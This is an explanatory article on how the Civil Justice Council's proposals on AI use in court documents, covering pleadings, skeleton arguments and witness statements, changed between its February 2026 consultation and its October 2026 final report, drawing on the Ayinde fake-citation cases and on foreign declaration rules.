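# How the Civil Justice Council's proposals on AI in court documents changed between consultation and final report

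## The Civil Justice Council and its review of AI in court documents

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) is a statutory body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, where the civil courts handle disputes outside the criminal law, such as those over contracts, debts, injuries and housing. In February 2026 it consulted on whether those courts need rules on using artificial intelligence to prepare court documents. Its final report, published in late October 2026, made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The recommendations cover mostly the same topics as the February proposals, but differ on points that matter to anyone who signs a witness statement or writes an expert report.

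### How a recommendation becomes a rule

Parliament set out the CJC's functions in the Civil Procedure Act 1997, in the section headed *Civil Justice Council* (1997). The CJC keeps the civil justice system under review, considers how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient, and makes proposals for research. It advises the judiciary and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. It refers proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, but cannot make rules itself.

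That power belongs to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR). These rules set out how cases run in the County Court, the High Court and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal. Under the section of the Act headed *Rule Committee* (1997), the committee's members are the Head of Civil Justice, the Deputy Head if there is one, and people appointed by the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor.

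According to the law firm Stewarts' *An introduction to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee*, the committee meets at least nine times a year and generally consults the people it thinks should be involved before proposing a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. The instrument is typically signed in June, for changes that take effect in October, or in December, for changes that take effect the following April, though the committee also makes ad hoc changes when it needs to. The Lord Chancellor can allow or disallow the rules. According to official notes on the making of the *Civil Procedure Rules*, rules allowed without changes follow Parliament's negative resolution procedure, so they become law unless Parliament objects. On that calendar, a rule based on the October 2026 report would not normally take effect before April 2027.

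Much of what the CJC wants would go into a practice direction (PD), a procedural text that supplements the rules and usually has a number, such as PD 32 on evidence. The Lord Chief Justice has the power to make practice directions for the civil courts and has nominated the Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge, to exercise it. In most instances the Lord Chancellor must approve them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Directions*. So when the CJC asks the Rule Committee for a new practice direction, it is asking the committee to draft one for the Master of the Rolls to make.

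Sir Geoffrey Vos was both Master of the Rolls and chair of the CJC when the final report came out. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group that wrote it, was the incoming Master of the Rolls, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). These overlapping roles probably make the recommendations more likely to be adopted, but do not give them legal force. Until the committee and the Master of the Rolls act, no witness has to sign the declaration the report recommends, and no lawyer breaks a rule merely by departing from the report.

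Individual judges need not wait for the CJC's recommendations to be adopted. On 9 November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction to experts in line with one of them. Any authority such an instruction has comes from the judge.

### Ayinde and the duties lawyers already had

Generative AI produces text, images or video in response to a user's instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which write by predicting what words come next, using patterns from a vast quantity of training text. Legal citations follow a regular pattern of two parties, a year, a court and a number. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation, along with a confident-sounding account of what the judge decided, for a case that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination.

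The leading English judgment on the problem is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave in the High Court on 6 June 2025. It covers two cases that the court heard together.

In the first, Mr Ayinde was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need for housing. His barrister, who was still a pupil (a trainee), drafted grounds that cited five cases that did not exist. One, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a genuine judgment about a charity's liability for business rates. The grounds also misstated the Housing Act 1996, presenting something the council may do as something it must do. The council's solicitor wrote to say that he could not find the cases. A month later he received an email, worded by the barrister, that dismissed the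 matter as "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie, who heard the council's application for costs, called that description grossly unprofessional. He ordered the barrister and the Haringey Law Centre, which was acting for Mr Ayinde, to pay the council £2,000 each.

Ritchie said he was not in a position to determine whether AI had anything to do with those five citations. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later accepted that she might have drawn on AI-generated summaries in her search results without realising it.

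The use of AI is much clearer in the companion case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In that damages claim over a financing agreement, the witness statements cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist, as Bristows recounts in *Divisional Court delivers stark warning on AI use*. The client admitted generating the citations with public AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor admitted relying on them without checking. Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* distinguishes the actual use of AI in *Al-Haroun* from the alleged use in the other case, but treats both as serious conduct issues.

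New Law Journal reported in *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) that neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings. According to Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA*, the court did refer the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

The judges said that freely available AI tools such as ChatGPT, as they stood in mid-2025, were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Lawyers who used them had a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applied to lawyers who relied on AI research done by someone else. The judges compared this with a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work.

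They could say this without making new law because the professional codes already covered it. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, must not draft a contention that they do not consider properly arguable, and must provide a competent standard of work. The solicitors' code is similar in substance. It forbids misleading the court by omission as well as by statement, and it keeps solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. A court that receives false material also has many sanctions available, from public criticism to contempt proceedings.

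The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had also published guidance on ChatGPT and similar software in January 2024, and the regulators of both branches of the profession had issued warnings in late 2023. The fake citations still reached the courts. One reading is that a new court rule against them would add little, because presenting an invented case is already a breach of duty. Another is that duties and guidance were not enough, so something more visible may be needed, such as a signed statement on the document itself. The CJC's working group had to choose between these readings for each kind of document.

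### The working group and its remit

According to the project page for the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the CJC agreed to set up the working group at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025. The High Court did not hear the two cases in *Ayinde* until May, so the review was not a reaction to them. *UK's Civil Justice Council establishes artificial intelligence-focused working group* (So, 2025) reported the group's existence on the day of the judgment, but that timing was a coincidence, or close to one.

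Birss, then Deputy Head of Civil Justice, chaired the group, with the High Court judge Mrs Justice Joanna Smith as his deputy. John Cuss, a solicitor, Dr John Sorabji, a barrister, and Professor Sue Prince, a lay representative, joined from the CJC's own membership. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, sent Lisa McClory, and the Bar Council sent Shobana Iyer. The project page also lists Dan Hoadley, the CJC's member for digital technology, but the membership list in the interim report does not. No member was appointed to represent expert witnesses.

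The terms of reference asked whether rules are needed to govern how legal representatives (regulated lawyers acting for a party) use AI to prepare court documents, including expert reports. They originally covered lawyers' use of AI on expert reports but not experts' own use. The Civil Justice Council extended them to include experts' use at the working group's request, as the group explained in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the interim report and consultation paper of 17 February 2026.

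The group used "rules" to mean procedural rules, including practice directions. It thought guidance for lawyers was the responsibility of their professional bodies, and asked about this in the first consultation question.

It left out several things, the largest being the use of AI by litigants in person, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. The whole review relied on lawyers being answerable to a regulator, which litigants in person are not. They must not knowingly mislead a court, but the group thought it inevitable that they would use AI, and that many would do so without appreciating the risks. It was also reluctant to discourage a tool that might help them bring or defend a claim. The group noted that a compulsory declaration might alert the judge to possible errors, but that litigants might ignore the requirement. It reached no final view in February, and by October it was recommending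 urgent work on the subject.

The review also excluded judges' use of AI. The judiciary has its own guidance on that, and a separate position statement allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

The group also excluded the use of AI to deliberately put false evidence before a court, though it described some of the methods. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos, have already begun to cause difficulty in the civil courts. "White text", which is wording hidden in a document so that a computer reads it and a person does not, can also cause difficulty. The group's proposals were for lawyers and experts working in good faith or, at worst, carelessly.

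### Four kinds of document, and whose words they contain

The Civil Justice Council defines a court document as one that someone creates to give to the court. Its working group sorted these documents into four categories.

Statements of case, also called pleadings, set out a party's claim or defence. Examples include Particulars of Claim, a Defence and Grounds of Appeal. A lawyer usually drafts and signs them, but the facts are the client's, and the client may sign a statement of truth to confirm that they believe the contents are true.

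Skeleton arguments are written outlines of the argument an advocate will make. The group included other advocacy documents in the same category, such as chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries, even where both sides have agreed the text. All these documents are in the lawyer's own words and name, and carry no statement of truth.

Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. A solicitor usually interviews the witness and prepares the document, so someone else's phrasing can enter the statement even when no computer is involved. At the earlier stages of a case, however, lawyers sometimes give statements themselves.

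Expert reports contain the opinion of a specialist, such as a surgeon or an accountant, and are meant to be in that person's words. Experts have separate duties under the CPR, and many answer to their own professional bodies.

The division largely follows professional responsibility. A lawyer who signs a skeleton argument vouches for it, so the court knows whom to ask if a case in it turns out to be fictitious. In a witness statement, the lawyer writes on behalf of a witness, and the court wants the witness's own words. Checking that every statement is accurate would not restore those words if AI had replaced them. The group therefore initially proposed declarations about AI essentially only where a lawyer or expert had used it to generate evidence, and otherwise relied on the signature on the document.

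### Administrative use

Nearly all office software now has some AI in it, so a rule covering every use would apply to almost every document. The working group therefore excluded what it called administrative uses, meaning software that corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech, makes a document accessible to a disabled user or helps with formatting, and does not otherwise generate substantive content. Substantive content is what a document asserts or argues. Software generates it by drafting a paragraph about who received the goods and when, but not by changing "recieved" to "received".

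The distinction is harder to maintain than those examples suggest. Legal research software is difficult to classify because it may only find a case, but what it finds can end up in a skeleton argument. The group's members disagreed about whether they should consider such software at all.

Correcting grammar is also hard to classify. It does no harm in a pleading, but for trial witness statements the group proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate the content, and it counted "rephrasing" the evidence as generating content. A tool that corrects a witness's grammar may well rephrase what the witness said. The group acknowledged that the distinctions vary with the context, and asked consultees whether it had drawn them in the right places. The final report kept a test based on substantive content, reworked as whether AI has "generated or influenced" that content.

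### From consultation to final report

The consultation ran from 17 February to midnight on 14 April 2026. Accounts differ on whether it had 18 questions or 19 because of a numbering mistake on the cover sheet for the Civil Justice Council's *CJC The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026). The numbering runs to 19, but item 4 is only the heading for the section on skeleton arguments. That leaves 18 items, some of which contain several questions. Seven concern witness statements and one concerns experts. Another, which is outside the four groups, concerns disclosure, the stage at which parties reveal relevant documents to each other.

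Respondents included Birmingham Law Society (*Response to consultation*, 2026). The Expert Witness Institute announced the day after the launch that it would respond (Mosby, 2026, *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*). The total number of respondents is hard to establish. According to the CJC's cover sheet for consultees, its reports list respondents, but press accounts of the final report give no figure. In his foreword, Birss thanks contributors for "the many responses" and says that the group considered all of them carefully (quoted in Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

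In the summer the working group issued a short update on the responses and its likely conclusions. Reed Smith's *A(I) believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* dates it to 30 June 2026, while Local Government Lawyer gives July. The final report was out by 30 October, about 21 months after the strategy meeting at which the CJC decided to look into the matter.

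## Statements of case and skeleton arguments: no declaration by lawyers

The working group's position on documents that lawyers write in their own name hardly changed between February and October. It first proposed no new rules on AI for statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, as long as each one names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. In the end, it recommended no general declaration of AI use for any of them. The Bar Council and two other consultees agreed. The Law Society wanted more disclosure, though how much more is unclear. Several foreign courts had already taken a different approach.

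### A name on the document

The Civil Justice Council's February paper gave consultees two options. The group preferred the first, under which a lawyer who used AI to draft a claim would put their name to it, as they usually would anyway, and would not have to mention the AI. The second would require the lawyer to make a specific declaration if they used AI. The group did not decide which uses the declaration would cover, and asked anyone who favoured it to suggest some.

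A lawyer's name on a court document is a safeguard against invented cases because of the lawyer's professional duties, which the judges in *Ayinde* had set out eight months earlier.

The lawyer's name matters more on a skeleton argument than on a statement of case, because a skeleton has no statement of truth and the name is the only assurance. Skeletons are also especially likely to contain invented cases. The group noted the difference between the two documents but still thought that clarity about who was responsible was the important factor for both.

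It gave the example of Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including Particulars of Claim. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates the firm, required it to name solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards, and a human lawyer oversees the documents. If a named person can take responsibility for a claim that software drafted, a barrister who uses a chatbot to put events in date order should be able to take responsibility for the result.

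The group's reasons for not going further were mostly practical. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, and the group thought it might soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used it. A solicitor who searches a database for cases on late delivery and reads the summary at the top of the results may have used AI without choosing to.

A duty to declare would also need a definition of what to declare. Few judges would want to hear about a spelling check, but many might want to know that a chatbot wrote the factual allegations. The group's members disagreed about research software, which is harder to classify because it might only find a case or might also generate the legal argument. Limiting the duty to skeleton arguments would not avoid the difficulty, because statements of case can and should contain legal submissions in numerous circumstances, though many should not.

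The group was also concerned that any statement going beyond an acknowledgement of responsibility would raise more questions for the court and slow cases down. For example, if a solicitor declared that AI had helped with the background section of a claim, the other side might want to know which tool she used, which paragraphs it wrote and who checked them.

The proposal also fitted guidance that the judiciary of England and Wales had issued in October 2025. Under that guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, depending on the context. Until the profession is familiar with the technology, however, judges may sometimes need to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and have them confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot. Judges in England could therefore already question a lawyer about AI, but under the group's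 proposal lawyers would not have to answer that question in advance in every case.

### Courts that require a statement

The group looked only briefly at other countries, found no consensus among them, and decided that a full review would not be the best use of its limited resources. But the rules that the Civil Justice Council quoted in February 2026 show how much a "declaration" can vary.

The local civil rules of 3 September 2024 in the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, required parties to disclose when they had used generative AI to prepare a brief, the American counterpart of a skeleton argument. The disclosure had to appear on the first page under a dedicated heading. The judge could then direct the party to identify the parts prepared with AI.

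Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, asked for much more in an order of 15 May 2025. It applied to any complaint, answer, motion, brief or other paper filed in his cases, including by people representing themselves. Anyone who had used generative AI had to say so, identify precisely which portions contained generated content, name the tool and explain how they had used it. They also had to certify that they had verified every citation to the law or the case record. A lawyer who failed to comply risked a financial penalty or referral to the state bar.

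In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales issued Practice Note SC Gen 23, which set out circumstances in which lawyers should not use AI to prepare affidavits, witness statements, written submissions or expert reports. An affidavit or witness statement had to include a statement that AI had not been used to generate its content. Lawyers had more freedom with written submissions, but if they used AI, the author had to verify in the body of the document that the authorities and legislation it cited existed, were accurate and were relevant to the proceedings.

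Singapore's lighter guidance allowed people to prepare court documents with AI, stressed accuracy and required no statement from lawyers at filing. However, the court could ask anyone who had used AI to declare that they had followed the guidance. The English judges' guidance is similar, in that judges ask about AI use only if they see a need to.

These statements give a judge different kinds of information. The heading on a Texas brief shows that AI was involved, but not whether anyone checked the result. A lawyer who uses the New South Wales wording confirms having checked it. Judge Arteaga wanted both, along with an account of how the lawyer had worked. That combination is the most informative, but it also takes the most work to prepare.

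The alternative the CJC consulted on was closest to the Texas rule, since it would have shown only whether a lawyer had used AI. The group mentioned the New South Wales verification in its survey of other countries but did not offer it to consultees as an option for pleadings or skeletons. Consultees who rejected the alternative were therefore rejecting the less useful kind of declaration, and only some of them also discussed verification.

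### The case against a declaration

In its April 2026 response, the Bar Council agreed with the proposal for both kinds of document. It argued that a barrister's existing duties are the same whether the barrister, a colleague or a computer produced the draft. In its view, a further rule would risk duplicating those duties and complicating matters without materially better protecting the court or the other parties.

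The Bar Council's most pointed argument was that there was "no principled basis" for making barristers disclose AI-assisted research when they need not disclose their use of commercial databases such as Westlaw. Barristers have long used those databases to trace authorities and develop arguments, and the databases increasingly include AI.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. In the same answer, the Bar Council accepted that some AI tools can generate authorities, whereas older ones only retrieve them. Elsewhere it declined to give a view on the reliability of AI research tools and noted that there was no consensus about individual products. A conventional database may fail to find a relevant case, but it does not make one up, and a rule could reasonably be based on that difference. The Bar Council replied that the duty to verify sources already deals with the risk. That may well be right,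 but it is a reason to think disclosure unnecessary rather than unprincipled.

On skeleton arguments, the Bar Council thought the court should be able to assume that barristers had followed Bar Council guidance. But in answer to the opening question, about the scope of the review, it warned that courts could not necessarily be confident in legal practitioners' AI literacy, and called for at least some rules, practice directions or guidance.

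It also said what it would accept if the CJC insisted on a declaration. For statements of case, the duty should cover only AI that generates text setting out evidence or asserting facts. For skeleton arguments, something like the New South Wales verification might be appropriate, because it would record only what practitioners already have to do. It thought a list of the types or uses of AI was unlikely to help and would probably burden both practitioners and the court.

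The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), responding in the same month, was more worried about what would happen after a lawyer made a declaration. It predicted satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the conduct of a case instead of its merits. A defendant might, for instance, allege that the claimant's solicitor had used AI on a chronology without declaring it, and ask for a penalty. APIL thought such disputes would inevitably add cost and delay. It also thought a declaration would undo some of the efficiency AI had brought to certain tasks and conflict with what it called the UK's "pro-innovation approach".

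Birmingham Law Society's legal technology committee similarly predicted that lawyers would have to decide how much technological help required disclosure, and that their opponents could challenge the decision. The committee expected a general duty to be formalistic, hard to apply consistently and of limited help to the court. It regarded the risk in advocacy documents as real, including the risk of superficially plausible but unsound legal analysis. But it thought a clear expectation that advocates answer for every citation and submission would protect the court better than a routine statement that they had used AI at some point. If the CJC wanted to do more, the committee preferred guidance telling lawyers who use AI to verify all authorities, quotations, references and propositions before filing.

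APIL and the Birmingham committee predicted satellite litigation but gave no examples from Texas, Pennsylvania or New South Wales, where courts had already introduced such requirements. The working group had no such evidence either, because it had decided against a detailed study of other countries. The prediction is plausible, especially for a rule like Judge Arteaga's, which required lawyers to identify every AI-generated passage. It is less convincing for a one-line confirmation that the authorities are genuine, because the other side can check that by looking them up.

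APIL supported declarations for experts and translators, whose work lawyers usually cannot check. A solicitor can find out whether a case exists, but would not have the knowledge to verify a surgeon's report. On APIL's view, a declaration is useful where the lawyer relying on a document cannot verify its contents, but lawyers can verify their own pleadings and skeleton arguments.

### What the Law Society wanted

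The Law Society, by contrast, called for "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to disclose the use of AI in court documents, or to declare that AI had not been used, but only "in prescribed circumstances", according to Carey, in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that training and good governance of AI systems must work alongside "new rules on transparency". According to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*, he added that other countries were acting to create the right conditions for responsible use in the courtroom, and that he saw no reason not to do the same here.

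Neither Carey nor New Law Journal specifies the prescribed circumstances. New Law Journal lists documents on which the Law Society wanted clearer guidance, including pleadings, skeleton arguments, chronologies, witness statements and expert reports. This does not mean that the Law Society wanted a duty to disclose AI use in all of them.

The two duties the Law Society described also closely match the working group's February proposals that experts disclose their use of AI and that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements. The Law Society may have wanted little more than that, or it may have wanted to include skeleton arguments too. Its response is not good evidence that solicitors' representatives favoured a declaration on every pleading.

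The Law Society preferred to introduce new rules gradually, with guidance and training in place, rather than press for immediate changes to the Civil Procedure Rules. It supported interim measures to give lawyers some certainty while they decided whether and how to use AI. It said new guidance was urgently needed from the SRA and from HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts. It also wanted a public consultation on AI across the whole justice system, arguing that the "stakes are high when AI is used in court" (quoted in Today's Family Lawyer, *Law Society calls for public consultation on use of AI in courts*).

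### The recommendation in October

By the summer, the law firm Weightmans had written in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) that the working group's update should reassure insurers and practitioners who were bringing AI into their work.

The final report did not recommend a general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, Local Government Lawyer reported. As in February, the group reasoned that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy and reliability of these documents under their existing professional obligations. It also rejected a general requirement to name the AI tool.

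Legal Futures said this kept the February position, including the condition that the document names the responsible lawyer. It quoted the group's conclusion that the starting point for regulation "should remain with legal representatives and their professional regulators". According to Carolino, the group opposed all declarations about AI except those it recommended for witnesses of fact and experts. None of these three accounts gives the recommendations' numbers.

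The group had proposed this outcome before anyone responded to the consultation, so the responses cannot explain it. The Bar Council, APIL and the Birmingham committee gave the group reasons to keep its proposal. The Law Society's call for disclosure, whichever documents it meant, did not persuade the group to extend declarations to lawyers' own work.

In February the group saw no need for any further rules on these documents, but in October it asked for a practice direction that would, among other things, consolidate and clarify the court's existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility when lawyers use AI. The practice direction would probably restate duties that a barrister writing a skeleton argument already has, in a place where she is more likely to read them. The request matches the Bar Council's view that there should be at least some rules or guidance, and comes close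 to the Birmingham committee's suggestion of explicit guidance on verification. However, Local Government Lawyer, Legal Futures and Carolino do not attribute the change to either response.

### An invented case, with and without a declaration

In a claim over building materials that arrived six weeks late, the supplier's barrister might ask a chatbot for a case showing that the buyer waited too long to complain. The chatbot could produce a plausible citation to a case that does not exist. She might then put it in her skeleton argument without looking it up, add her name and file it.

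Under the working group's recommended approach, nothing in the skeleton draws attention to the citation. The buyer's solicitor searches for the case, cannot find it and asks for a copy. If the barrister then checks and withdraws it, the solicitor has lost perhaps a few hours. If she relies on it in court, she is in breach of her professional duties, whichever program produced it. According to the Civil Justice Council's February paper, the court could then make her pay the costs she has wasted, strike out the case, or refer her to her regulator or even the police.

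These powers have a deterrent effect, but a court can use them only after somebody has noticed the problem. Until then, the other side checks the citations, as the local council's solicitor did in *Ayinde*. A buyer without a lawyer might not know how to look up a cited case, and the judge would then have to check it.

Suppose the court has a rule like the one in Texas. If the barrister complies, the solicitor and the judge will see from a heading on the first page that AI was involved, and they may check the citations sooner. The heading would become less useful as AI spread, because if it appeared on nearly every skeleton, it would not help a judge decide which ones to check. The rule would also fail if the barrister had taken the case from an AI-generated summary in her search results without realising what it was. She would leave the heading out in good faith, and readers might then be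 less suspicious of the citation.

A rule like the one in New South Wales would address the mistake more directly. Before filing, the barrister would have to state in the skeleton argument that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. If she took that statement seriously, she would look the case up, and a single search would reveal the false citation. The best argument for a declaration is that it could prompt a lawyer who knows her duty but is in a hurry to check her authorities while that would still prevent the harm. A more careless barrister would sign without checking. The court would then have a false verification as well as a false citation, which might make it harder for her to pass the matter off as an oversight, but the buyer's solicitor would still have had to find the problem.

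Verification is less reliable when a chatbot misdescribes a genuine case. A search for the reference would find a real judgment, and only reading it would show that it does not support the argument. A barrister who had read the chatbot's summary but not the judgment could sign the New South Wales wording and honestly believe it. The working group raised a related concern that errors and biases language models pick up from their training data might be harder to identify than hallucinations.

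The New South Wales rule also has the same weakness as the Texas one, in that it applies only when lawyers know they have used AI. A court could avoid this by requiring the author of every skeleton argument to confirm that they had looked up and read each authority. The confirmation would not mention AI, so nobody would have to decide whether a search engine's summary counted as AI, and a barrister who copied a citation from such a summary without realising it was AI-generated would still have to check it. The drawback is that every skeleton argument would need one more formal statement, including those by lawyers who have never used a chatbot.

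## The declaration first proposed for trial witness statements, and the responses

In February 2026, the working group proposed that witness statements for trial include a declaration that AI had not generated their content. It thought this unnecessary for lawyers' own documents. The other side can look up a case that a barrister cites, but not a witness's memory, and a judge who doubts a witness's account can do little more than hear the witness questioned about it. Consultees disagreed about the proposal, and by the summer the group was asking whether the courts already had adequate safeguards.

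### The witness's own words

In a civil trial, a witness's written statement usually replaces evidence-in-chief, the account the witness would otherwise give aloud in answer to questions from their own side. The other side then cross-examines the witness. Judges can insist on hearing evidence-in-chief in person, but they rarely did so in the Business and Property Courts, the specialist courts for commercial, property and similar disputes, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Witness statement working group Final Report* (2019). A judge may therefore hear little from a witness except answers in cross-examination, with the rest of the evidence in a document that a solicitor probably typed.

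PD 32 sets the basic standard for witness statements. Paragraph 18.1, as quoted in Lawson's *CPR Witness Statements* (2023), requires the witness's own words only "if practicable", but the requirement to use the witness's own language has no such exception. The qualification leaves a solicitor some room to tidy up the wording but does not specify how much. Paragraph 18.2 requires the statement to separate what the witness knows first-hand from what the witness learned elsewhere.

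The Civil Justice Council's working group thought that a lawyer who transcribes a witness's words complies with paragraph 18 of PD 32. But PD 32 does not address lawyers who leave the transcription to software, and no general rule requires them to check the result.

PD 57AC is stricter. It applies to trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts signed on or after 6 April 2021, and a "trial" can be the final hearing of a single issue. It was meant to deal with "over-long, over-lawyered" statements. Gatehouse Chambers' *A new approach to witness statements in the Business and Property Courts* (2021) takes that phrase from a July 2020 report by the Witness Evidence Working Group. Concern about lawyers' phrasing in witnesses' evidence therefore predates ChatGPT.

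Lewis Silkin's *Practice Direction 57AC and trial witness statements in practice* (2022) summarises the requirements. A statement must keep to relevant facts that the witness knows personally, and list the documents the witness has looked at to give the evidence. It must not quote from those documents at length. The witness signs a confirmation that they have read and understood the main provisions, and the law firm Browne Jacobson reproduces its wording.

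If the party has a lawyer, the lawyer also signs a certificate of compliance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *CPR PD57AC with Appendix* (2022) defines this lawyer as someone authorised to conduct litigation who was responsible for making sure the witness understood what a trial statement is for and what belongs in it.

PD 57AC also discourages leading questions. The draft *Appendix to Practice Direction 57AC* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020) defined these as questions that suggest a desired answer, or that put words into a witness's mouth or information into their mind. A lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting" the statement, but its content should come from, and not go beyond, the notes or record of what the witness said.

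The Civil Justice Council quoted the 2025 White Book, the standard practitioners' commentary on the CPR, which acknowledged that there was no specific guidance on generative AI in witness statements. The White Book nevertheless said that the emphasis on the witness's own words and personal knowledge "generally appears to preclude any use" of it in drafting. The Council also quoted a narrower version, in which the rules seem to prevent generative AI "at least to the extent that it suggests any substantive content". A program that only corrects punctuation would probably be acceptable under the narrower version but might not be under the broader one.

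Both versions are hedged, and the White Book is commentary, not law. In early 2026, a solicitor who wanted to run her interview notes through a chatbot would have found a strong warning against it, but no rule that mentioned AI. Even using AI to help transcribe a witness's words was in doubt, as the working group had heard a suggestion that this might breach PD 57AC.

### Three kinds of statement

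The group took the distinction between trial statements and other statements from PD 57AC and applied it to every civil court. It did not consider extending the whole of PD 57AC to those courts because it thought this was beyond its terms of reference.

The group saw no relevant difference between pleadings and statements that are not for trial, such as those supporting a request for more time or for an injunction, so it proposed the same approach. The statement would include the name of the lawyer responsible for preparing it, or possibly just the firm's name, and there would be no further rules about AI.

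The group offered an alternative here as well, but the main text of its paper and the list of questions at the back described it differently. In the main text, a lawyer would have to declare any use of AI except uses that generate no text, such as transcription, and perhaps help with drafting sections that summarise background facts or the procedural history. The list of questions asked about a declaration making clear whether the lawyer had used AI at all, so consultees who worked through the list were considering a rule without those exceptions.

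The group found it difficult to see how AI could have any part in preparing the substantive text of trial witness statements under PD 57AC, beyond transcribing what the witness said. It proposed a rule requiring a declaration that AI had not generated their content.

Trial statements in all other civil cases, including personal injury claims, would have carried the same declaration next to the statement of truth. This would have been a bigger change than in the Business and Property Courts, where lawyers already certify trial statements and would have had one more thing to certify. In other cases, Part 32 of the CPR does not require lawyers to declare anything about how they prepared a witness's evidence, and the group wanted to amend it.

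The wording of that third proposal was also unclear. According to the main text, Part 32 should require the declaration "if AI has been used, other than for transcription". Read literally, a lawyer who had not used AI would make no declaration, while one who had used it would have to declare that it had not generated the content. In its list of questions, the group dropped the condition and asked about a declaration on every such statement, which is presumably what it meant.

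### What a lawyer would have signed

The declaration would state that AI had not been used to generate the statement's content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. For cases outside PD 57AC, the group said that the "relevant legal professional" would make the declaration. The proposal for cases under PD 57AC did not name a signatory, but elsewhere the group described the idea as part of the lawyer's duty to certify. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, also took the proposal to mean that lawyers would make the declaration.

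A solicitor can vouch for her own use of AI more easily than for a witness's. Suppose a witness asks a chatbot to write up his memories the night before he meets her, and learns the result more or less by heart. She writes down what he tells her and signs the declaration in good faith, although the chatbot produced much of the content. A careful solicitor would first ask him whether he had used AI, but the proposal did not require her to.

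The proposal was also limited to statements prepared with a lawyer's help. People without lawyers (litigants in person) would not have had to make the new declaration, although PD 57AC applies to them too. The Bar Council thought any prohibition on AI suggested in the consultation should apply equally to litigants in person, because the public interest was the same.

"Prohibiting" is a fair description of the declaration. The group proposed that experts could use AI as long as they explained how, but a lawyer preparing a trial statement would have had no space for an explanation. As with the statement that New South Wales requires, the lawyer would have declared only what AI had not been used for. If AI had rewritten a paragraph, she could not truthfully have signed, even if she was willing to disclose this.

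An example shows the reason for such a strict approach. A site manager tells his solicitor, "It turned up late, gone two I think, and some of the bags were wet." The solicitor asks a program to tidy this up, and it produces, "The delivery arrived shortly after 2 pm and the bags were wet." The site manager reads the new version, finds nothing wrong with it and signs. But his doubt about the time is gone, and "some of the bags" has become all of them. If the supplier's case is that only three bags were damp, the program has changed the evidence on the point in dispute without anyone lying.

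Most of the verbs in the declaration describe changes like these, but "rephrasing" is much broader and includes changes that affect only the wording. If the program had written, "It was late. It arrived after two, I think, and some of the bags were wet," the manager's doubt and the number of bags would have stayed the same, but the solicitor still could not have signed the declaration because the evidence had been rephrased.

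The group's general definition of administrative uses included correcting grammar. But in discussing PD 57AC, the group said that a lawyer who used AI to improve a witness's grammar, or to phrase something better, would appear to go beyond what the practice direction permits.

The same sentence acknowledged that lawyers might make such improvements themselves. Under the proposal, a solicitor who deleted "I think" by hand could still truthfully declare that AI had not altered the evidence. In the Business and Property Courts she would also have to certify compliance with PD 57AC, which might stop her, but in other courts she would have nothing more to sign. There is some justification for treating the program more strictly, because the solicitor heard how sure the manager sounded and answers to a regulator, but the deletion does the same damage to the evidence in either case.

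The group also said that statements prepared with AI could be misleading unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses. With a recording, someone could compare the witness's words with the lawyer's draft. The group did not propose a duty to keep one, so the court would have had to rely on the lawyer's declaration.

Practitioners noticed how broad the wording was. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) said in its summary that witness statements "must remain free from any AI input" and that AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of them. This summary is stricter than the proposal, which allowed transcription and did not require a declaration on statements outside trials. An expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* expected the consultation to lead to sensible guardrails but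 said precision was needed.

### Trial statements and other statements

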